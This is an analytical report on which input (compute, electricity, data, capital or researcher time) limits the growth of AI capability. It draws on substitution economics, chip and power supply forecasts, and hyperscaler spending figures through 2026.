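# Which Input Limits the Growth of AI Capability: Compute, Energy, Data, Capital or Researcher Time

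## What it means for one input to limit AI progress

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need five inputs: compute (the calculations that AI chips carry out, counted in operations), energy (mostly electricity for the data centres that hold the chips), data for their models to learn from, capital to cover the costs, and the time of researchers who look for better ways to use the rest. Supplies of these inputs grow at different speeds, and forecasters disagree about which one holds AI back. The answer matters for policy. A government that restricts chip exports, for instance, slows a foreign developer that is short of chips much more than one that is short of skilled staff.

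An input is the *binding constraint* when, given how much of the other inputs is available, a little more of it would speed progress more than a little more of any other. This definition doesn't specify how to measure progress, and which input is binding also depends on how easily one can replace another.

### Where the inputs enter

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text and code through a neural network, which adjusts itself to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes this as training a predictor and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining takes a great deal of compute, a proportionate amount of electricity, and data in the ordinary sense of things people have written.

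In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, among other things, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The data RL needs are tasks whose answers a computer can check. A company could run short of fresh text while it still had plenty of these tasks, or run short of tasks while it still had plenty of text.

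Before committing to a large training run, researchers test their ideas on smaller ones. This takes researcher time and *experiment compute*, the share of compute that goes to testing ideas. It produces *algorithmic progress*, which means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Running the finished model takes *inference compute*, and paying users bring in capital. The company can also use copies of the model for its own research, so that inference compute becomes a kind of research labour. Growth models of AI are meant to capture this feedback.

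All four activities use the same chips. A company that serves more users this month has fewer chips left for experiments, unless it buys more.

### Three measures of progress

*Pretraining loss*, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. Lower is better. A loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41 percent, on a geometric average. Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens in RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores also shift with the training data and with how a model splits text into tokens, which makes comparisons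 between companies difficult.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores about 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174. Because the index covers finished models, it includes gains from reinforcement learning (RL). However, its units are set by convention. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares them to IQ points, in that a 15-point step at the top of the scale need not be the same amount of ability as one lower down.

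A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure and applies it mainly to software tasks. Cotra (March 2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,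 calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own internal work.

Which of these measures we use can change which input appears scarce. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gap largely to RL. Mowshowitz likewise sees little change in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only loss over those years might have concluded that pretraining had run out of some input, even though the ECI kept rising. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress loss misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI at a constant loss rose about 52 percent as fast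 as the best scores in that group (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the same share applies to the leading closed models.

### The law of the minimum

The simplest theory of a limiting input comes from farming. Carl Sprengel proposed it in 1826 to guide the use of fertiliser, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later popularised it, so it is now called Liebig's law of the minimum. Under this law, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a plant's needs limits how fast the plant grows. If a field lacks phosphorus, adding nitrogen won't help the crop.

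A calculator on a Stanford course page shows how the law would apply to AI. It takes the yearly growth of chip production (45 percent by default), memory bandwidth (28 percent), network capacity (35 percent) and energy for data centres (15 percent), and returns the smallest of the four as the growth of usable compute. With the default values, energy is the limit and usable compute grows by 15 percent a year. The page describes the tool as a teaching toy, and its result doesn't match recent growth. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Probably 15 percent is too low for the growth of power available to AI, and newer chips also perform many more operations per watt. The better chips are a case of one input replacing another, since they reduce the electricity needed for the same computation.

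The law has a mixed record even on plants. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, show that it is a crude approximation of the chemistry by which organisms turn nutrients into growth. They fitted it and two smoother formulas to eight existing sets of growth data. It fitted the two sets on algae about as well as the other formulas did, but it fitted poorly for the six on wetland plants grown with varying amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus, apparently because both nutrients were limiting growth at once. *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* reports that the bacterium's growth matched the law's predictions when ammonium was very scarce and mostly exceeded them when there was more. The law therefore seems to predict growth fairly well under severe shortages but poorly under mild ones.

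The law does not hold when inputs can replace each other. An animal that can live on either of two foods does not starve when one is missing. So for any two inputs to AI, it is useful to ask how far one can make up for the other.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The inputs are called *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1. The closer σ is to 0, the less the company changes its mix, because neither input is much use without the other.

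The constant-elasticity production function builds σ into a formula for output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for AI research, with K as experiment compute, L as research labour and F as the effective research effort that the two yield together:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), is used instead. As σ falls towards 0, F approaches the smaller of K and L, as in Liebig's law. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* model essential nutrients with a formula of the same form and derive Liebig's law as its extreme case.

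How much extra research labour raises F depends on σ. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and start at one unit each, so that F is 1, and research labour then rises to 10 while compute stays at 1. For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Adding more labour only shrinks the second term towards zero, so F stays below 1/0.5 = 2 however many researchers the company hires. For σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, about 3.2. For σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², about 4.3.

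| σ | F with labour at 10 | F with labour at 100 | Gain from doubling compute, starting at labour 10 | Gain from doubling labour, starting at labour 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (Liebig's law) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 21% | 73% |

When σ is 0.5, compute is clearly the limiting input, because doubling it adds 83 percent to research effort, while doubling the number of researchers adds only 5 percent. When σ is 2, doubling the researchers adds more than doubling compute, even though the company already has plenty of researchers. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't determine which input is limiting. Percentage gains don't either, because doubling labour takes ten more units and doubling compute takes one. Each added unit of compute still adds about three times as much research effort as an added unit of labour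 when σ is 2. A company choosing between them needs to know the gain per dollar, which depends on prices as well as σ.

People who work on AI disagree about the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu describe both positions. One is that more thought can replace some experiments, because researchers with more time design tests more carefully, pick better ideas and try them at small scale first. Sceptics hold that even well-thought-out ideas eventually have to be tested with a lot of compute. Statistical estimates so far, including Whitfill and Wu's own two, fall on both sides of 1.

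### A limit on what, for whom and for how long

Disputes about bottlenecks often confuse limits on the level of AI capability with limits on its rate of growth. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort governs how fast algorithms improve, so the ceiling of 2 in the example limits the rate. A company with unlimited researchers and a fixed stock of chips would keep improving its methods, but at most twice as fast as before at any given state of the art. A limit on the level is a stronger claim, and evidence that growth has slowed does not establish it. Such a limit would apply if, for example, a model could learn only so much from a fixed body of text, no matter how much compute the developer used.

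A company may also be short of an input that is not scarce worldwide. A start-up can fail to raise money even in a year when investors are putting large sums into the industry. A rich company can relieve its own shortage by outbidding rivals for chips or hiring away their researchers, without changing the world's total. Averages across the industry can hide such differences. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024, breaks down the rise in the best ECI scores by company. The slope for the industry roughly doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. It would be hard to explain why the two companies sped up a year apart by pointing to a worldwide input, such as total chip production.

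Which input limits AI progress also depends on the period in question. Over a few months, the stock of working chips and the number of experienced researchers hardly change. In ten years, companies can build chip factories and power stations, and universities can train a new generation of researchers. The limiting input can also change as people respond to it. *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum* describes bacteria that grew for many generations on scarce magnesium and nitrogen. Magnesium held them back at first, but they adapted to make do with less of it, and nitrogen then began to matter. Companies have a strong incentive to adapt similarly, since they gain most by using less of whatever is scarcest. A claim that power will limit AI in 2027 therefore requires different evidence from a claim that it will do so in the 2030s.

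### Signs that an input binds

A high price relative to cost is the easiest sign to observe. Whoever controls the scarcest layer can charge the most, which is how the Stanford page explains the extraordinary profit margins of the chip designer Nvidia. But high margins can also come from a lack of competition. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia holds a huge share of the market for AI chips, so part of its margin may reflect market power that would remain even if supply grew. How margins change as supply grows is therefore better evidence of scarcity than how high they are.

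Queues form when prices do not rise enough to match demand to supply. Buyers wait for chips, developers wait to connect data centres to the grid, and researchers inside a company wait for time on its computers. Queues are good evidence of a shortage but an unreliable measure of its size, because a buyer who expects rationing may order more than it needs, and a developer may apply for grid connections at several sites when it means to build at one.

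The most direct test of whether an input limits output is to change its supply and see whether output changes. Oceanographers do this by adding nutrients to samples of seawater and checking whether the microscopic algae in them grow faster. Browning and Moore (2023), in *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, gathered such experiments from around the world. Nitrogen limited growth in the subtropical gyres (the great rotating currents), iron was most often the limit where deep water wells up, and both frequently limited growth together in the regions between. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on the AI industry, so they rely on shocks that happen anyway, such as an export ban, a delayed data centre or the departure of a research team. The effects may take many months to reach a released model. Changing one input can also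 give a misleading result. *A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* describes simultaneous co-limitation, in which growth responds to two nutrients together but to neither on its own. Similarly, if a company lacked both chips and the power to run them, a delivery of chips would change nothing, and an observer could wrongly conclude that chips did not matter.

As that example suggests, some of the five inputs depend on others. Money buys chips, which need power, and it also pays for researchers and some of the data. A chip and its electricity are close to perfect complements once the chip is in place, whereas compute and researchers may well be able to replace each other, so a single σ cannot describe the whole system. Capital differs from the other inputs because it does nothing until someone spends it. It limits progress when a company could buy more of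 the other inputs at current prices but lacks the funds. If nobody has chips to sell, more money mostly raises their price. One shortage can also look like several different ones. If a substation is missing a transformer and a hall full of chips stands idle, the researchers experience a shortage of compute and the finance department sees rising rents for data-centre space, but more chips or more money would help very little until the transformer arrives.

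## Supply forecasts for chips and electricity

To estimate how much compute AI companies will have in 2030, forecasters list the stages between a blank silicon wafer and a working chip in a powered building. They estimate the capacity and growth of each stage, convert the results into a common unit and see which stage reaches its limit first. This method applies Liebig's law, which says that the scarcest input limits growth, to industry. It works well for a processor and its memory, since neither can replace the other, but less well for a grid connection, since a developer can build a gas plant instead.

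Forecasts usually measure chip supply in *H100-equivalents*, after Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A newer chip with twice the peak speed counts as two. Growth rates are uncertain, so careful forecasters work with ranges. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (August 2024) uses low, middle and high guesses for each input and links some of the inputs to each other. For example, it sets the correlation between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production at 0.5, on the reasoning that investors who pay for a lot of chips will also pay to power them. Without such links, the model would produce too many futures in which one stage of supply grows quickly while another does not grow at all.

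### Chips, packaging and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in *fabs*, factories that print circuits onto wafers. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC's most advanced lines could produce about 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024, and that the two million H100s expected that year would use about 5 percent of the capacity of the process that made them. Apple alone used about 90 percent of TSMC's newest process in 2023. Nvidia's margins are high enough that it could probably outbid Apple, so AI chip production can grow for some time by taking wafers from phones and laptops. Once AI chips fill the advanced lines, further growth will depend on new fabs and better designs. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by about 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023.

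The next stage is *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor to stacks of memory in a single unit. Packaging was the tightest point in the supply chain in 2024 because a new plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. TSMC was raising output of its version, CoWoS, from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to a planned 34,000 in December 2024, and it intended to increase output by 60 percent a year through 2026.

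The stacks are *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. When Epoch AI wrote, memory makers had already sold nearly all their HBM output until 2026, and much of the growth in output came from production lines that had previously made ordinary memory. The shortage has since worsened. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of HBM had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

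### Buildings, grid connections and generators

Finished chips need a data centre with power and cooling. Data centres usually take one to two years to build, but according to INFORMS's *AI's Energy Challenge* (2026), the wait for a grid connection can be much longer. In 2024 Epoch AI found that a transformer could take up to two years to arrive, that new power plants in the United States waited five years on average to connect, and that a transmission line typically took ten. The IEA expects a single AI server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, to have the peak electricity demand of 65 households by 2027, which puts pressure on the supply of transformers and power electronics.

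More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure doesn't measure AI's demand, because it includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries that would add supply, and some of the projects will never be built. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW of these projects connect in the near term. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviews policies including rules that would clear out speculative requests by making applicants show that a project is mature, or commit money, to keep their place.

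Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity, and BloombergNEF reports that many plan to do so with gas. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that its gas capacity must exceed demand by 30 to 70 percent. The load can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so the operator needs batteries to smooth it. Turbines are also scarce, and orders for them rose 70 percent in 2025. About a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building by April 2026. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, but doubts that this route will be faster for data centres at scale.

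### From one gigawatt to a training run

To convert power into compute, forecasters first estimate how many chips a gigawatt can run. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 0.9 million per gigawatt, or 1,100 watts each. An actual H100 needs about 1,700 watts once networking, other processors and cooling are included, so a gigawatt would run only about 590,000 of them. The difference comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do more computation per watt and made up most of OpenAI's compute by then. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has only recently started to ship.

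The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt varies from site to site. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 GW, or about 640,000 per gigawatt.

The second step goes from chips to operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. No training run keeps its chips fully busy. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which could in theory have yielded about 10²⁶ operations, and used 4 × 10²⁵ of them, or 40 percent. With the same utilisation, one gigawatt gives:

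900,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations

Training at 8-bit precision would roughly double that. The largest publicly known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a gigawatt for 100 days would allow a run about six times as large.

By this arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 64 GW. In 2024, Epoch AI expected a run of that size to need only about 6 GW in 2030. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient as those used for Llama, that a switch to 8-bit training would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. The forecast therefore depends as much on assumptions about efficiency and duration as on the number of power stations.

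### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, checked against events

The 2024 study examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow on its own.

| Constraint | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
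| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | signal delays in current hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The latency limit arises because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another. Each batch must pass through every layer of the network, and the chips must exchange results at each step. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a run can't finish in a reasonable time, no matter how many chips the developer owns.

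American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 at 15 percent growth a year. Ordinary computing would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the 30 GW and could devote 80 percent of its share, or about 8 GW, to one training run.

Considering all four constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations was probably feasible, which would be enough to continue the trend. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second, with latency much less of a concern. Its estimate for data was the most uncertain, spanning more than three orders of magnitude. The order of power and chips was not firm. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chips, because the energy industry is less concentrated and could probably add 100 GW if it planned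 three to five years ahead.

More than two years later, the chip forecast looks accurate. The study assumed that the number of chips produced would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and that chip performance would improve by 44 percent a year. Multiplying the two means that new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. By Epoch AI's later count, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

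The power forecast was too cautious about the largest companies. A third of 30 GW is 10 GW, and OpenAI's internal forecasts put it at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI found that the most compute in any one data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, and by mid-2026 New Carlisle had passed 1 GW, the bottom of the forecast range for a single site in 2030. The researchers had deliberately limited power growth to what utilities and independent analysts predicted, because they couldn't tell how much unprecedented investment would increase it.

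The forecast of training runs is harder to check. Fourfold growth a year from the largest runs of 2024, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, is the largest on record, but developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025 and may well have trained larger ones. The ranking of power ahead of chips also remains untested, because neither has yet stopped the growth. In its later report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still judged growth to 2030 feasible. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, alongside a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation.

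### The International Energy Agency's outlook

The IEA starts from electricity demand rather than from training runs. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 55 GW. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raised that figure slightly, to about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

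The IEA's April report lists obstacles to faster growth in both electricity and chips: slow grid connections, scarce gas turbines, bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing and a shortage of HBM. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a total planned capacity of around 50 GW, about the peak demand of Great Britain (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). The grid problem is severe in some of the main growth markets, where, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole grid's current peak demand. Many of them will presumably open late or never.

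The IEA's projection is difficult to reconcile with the recent growth in compute. In April it expected electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also continue to gain about 28 percent a year in operations per watt, as they did from 2010 to 2024, the compute those centres supply will rise about tenfold in five years. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate, and five years at that rate would multiply it by more than 240. Part of the gap may be due to measurement. AI-focused data centres used only 50 percent more electricity in 2025, perhaps because many of the chips arrived late in the year and because new ones do more per watt. Even so, either the growth of compute will slow sharply before 2030 or the IEA's figure is too low. The agency says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios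 less likely, and that demand could exceed its projection after 2030, once investment has relieved those bottlenecks.

### Why larger projects take longer

Capacity forecasts usually assume smooth growth, but in an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that growth should slow as projects grow, because each increase in scale forces a company to build something it could previously rent or buy.

| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time in years |
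|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Every tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once when returns are so uncertain. They fund one step, wait for the company to build the capacity and sell the product, and then decide on the next. With longer lead times, they learn about returns later and fund the next step later. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote, and its stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Accounting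 for longer lead times, Epoch AI estimated around 2035.

Some companies have built much faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A company can also apply for permits before it has the money, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could shorten the process further. Epoch AI conceded that the extra delay might be as little as four months for each tenfold increase.

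The slowdown has not appeared so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both faster than the essay's 2.2-fold. Investors evidently did not wait for results from each step before funding the next. But this is weak evidence about the longest lead times, because capacity that opened in 2026 needed no new fabs. The test of the argument would be the $300 billion row of the table.

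### How frontier companies can outgrow the industry

A company can take over existing capacity instead of building more. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. Allowing three to six months for installation, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were working. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of the working total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent, and the share was probably under half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest ran social media recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and models for biology and robotics, among other uses.

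The leading companies have been increasing their share of the world's compute. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power will grow about 2.5-fold a year in 2026 and 2027, somewhat slower than before. A company can also avoid the wait for construction by renting capacity from a competitor. In one of the larger recent transfers, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI.

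Epoch AI estimates how long leading AI companies can expand their compute faster than the world's stock grows. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples, their share rises by a third each year, passing 40 percent after two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent after five. After that, no leading company could grow faster than the supply of chips and electricity allows. These growth rates are illustrative, and the limit would come sooner if four or five companies grew this fast. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

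For the next few years, then, a worldwide chip shortage won't necessarily limit the frontier companies, because they can outbid other buyers, who will have to make do with fewer chips.

### Has electricity replaced chips as the limit?

Several writers in 2026 argued that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* describes compute as available to anyone with enough money, and electricity as the new limit. Sandeep Prakash made a similar argument for INFORMS, which publishes a professional magazine on operations research. He wrote that in many regions new data centres wait for power and permits rather than hardware, and that opposition from residents and officials had blocked $18 billion of projects in a year. Such opposition is a real obstacle where it occurs, but the sum is small compared with the hundreds of billions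 the industry is investing. A summary in Morales's report on the IEA outlook also identifies power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck.

Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that energy as a whole isn't scarce, but that companies lack reliable capacity where and when they need it. Cost figures support his view. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that enough gas plant capacity to power one H100 would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build and about $2,000 to run, while the chip itself cost about $30,000. A company could therefore pay twice the normal price for electricity and barely change the cost of a training run. Few buyers would cancel a project because of power prices, but many might have to wait for a supply.

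The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suggests that electricity is not the only limit. Chip makers can't get enough HBM to meet orders, and the IEA expects that to continue through 2027. If electricity alone were the limit, they should have chips to spare, because customers without power for more chips would eventually stop ordering. Some customers may be ordering early for buildings that aren't ready, which would exaggerate the shortage, but there is little sign of chips piling up in warehouses. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. This evidence isn't decisive, because a sensible company times its chip orders to arrive when power is available.

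The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. A shortage of chips could explain the rise, but so could a shortage at any other stage of the supply chain, because the rental price covers a chip that is already installed and powered.

Chip supply can still rise sharply when a manufacturer has secured the parts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and the switch to a more powerful model doubled the compute delivered in a single quarter, to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At the 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent calculated above, the chips would need about 2.2 GW. No grid can connect that much new load in one region in three months, although the chips will go to many regions.

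The evidence suggests that chips and power are both holding back the build-out. The memory shortage limits how many AI chips the world can make, probably until about 2028. Grid connections limit where companies can install those chips, and are likely to be the first obstacle in regions such as Northern Virginia. A company with sites in many regions can work around a local power shortage by moving its chips to where power is available, but there is no comparable way around a memory shortage.

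### What happens when an input becomes scarce

Supply forecasts are weakest on how people respond to shortages. Manufacturers converted ordinary memory lines to HBM because AI customers would pay more. Bitcoin miners are converting their sites, which already have large grid connections, to AI data centres. Prakash suggests scheduling training for hours when wind or solar power is plentiful, and operators who agree to reduce their load at peak times can sometimes connect sooner. But chips are much more expensive than the electricity they use, so leaving them idle for a few hours to save power wastes the more expensive input, and supply figures don't include this cost. Forecasters could in principle model these responses, but they would need to know how much each side would pay, and most of the contracts are private.

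Efficiency gains also weaken the link between power and useful work, so gigawatts alone can understate much of the growth in AI capacity. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while new uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, although computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

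Supply forecasts also cannot show how much capability additional compute will produce. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Epoch AI inferred that AI might advance as dramatically as it had between those two models. That inference assumes that the past relation between compute and performance will hold, which forecasts of wafer or electrical transformer supply cannot confirm. The effect of additional compute also depends on how companies use it. In a forecast of power for frontier training, Epoch AI estimated that AI power is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. If a company uses its next gigawatt for experiments, the benefit depends on what its researchers discover, whereas using it to serve customers brings in revenue first.

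## What company accounts show about money as a limit

A company with enough money can buy the other inputs only as fast as suppliers can provide them. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If they had agreed, most of the money would have remained unspent for years while manufacturers built new chip factories.

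A very large sum therefore doesn't by itself show that capital limits progress. Capital is the binding constraint only when good projects go unfunded, and whether a project is good depends on returns that nobody knows yet. GATE, an economic model of AI development, implies that the best course would be to invest $25 trillion today. If that is right, nearly all the good projects are going unfunded, but Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion prediction dubious.

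Investment can also stop because new projects are no longer worth funding. S&P Global (2026) describes investment cycles as turning when the next project no longer earns more than it costs to finance. This slows the growth of compute, as a shortage of willing lenders does, but finding more lenders would not fix it. The slowdown lasts until AI earns more or becomes cheaper to build or finance.

### Capital spending and commitments

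Much of the money passes through the *hyperscalers*, the companies that build and run the largest data centres. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, their capital spending rose 73 percent, from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and the consensus figure for 2026 is $777 billion, a further rise of 87 percent. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

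The companies have also signed contracts for later years. Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle includes $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion of other orders (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet has more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has more than $800 billion. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so the amount due in any one year is much smaller than the total, and part of the money is for things other than data centres.

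These contracts delay the effect of any shortage of money. A company that loses confidence in AI in 2027 will still have to pay for much of what it ordered in 2026, and will still receive the chips.

### Cash flow and borrowing

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their ordinary business. The usual measure of this ability is *free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus capital spending. Epoch AI estimated from company filings between early 2023 and early 2026 that capital spending at the five companies was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash from operations by about 23 percent. On those trends, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

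Spending overtook cash from operations roughly on schedule. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Spending had never before exceeded cash from operations in data going back to 2011. Alphabet and Meta crossed that line sooner than their own trends implied.

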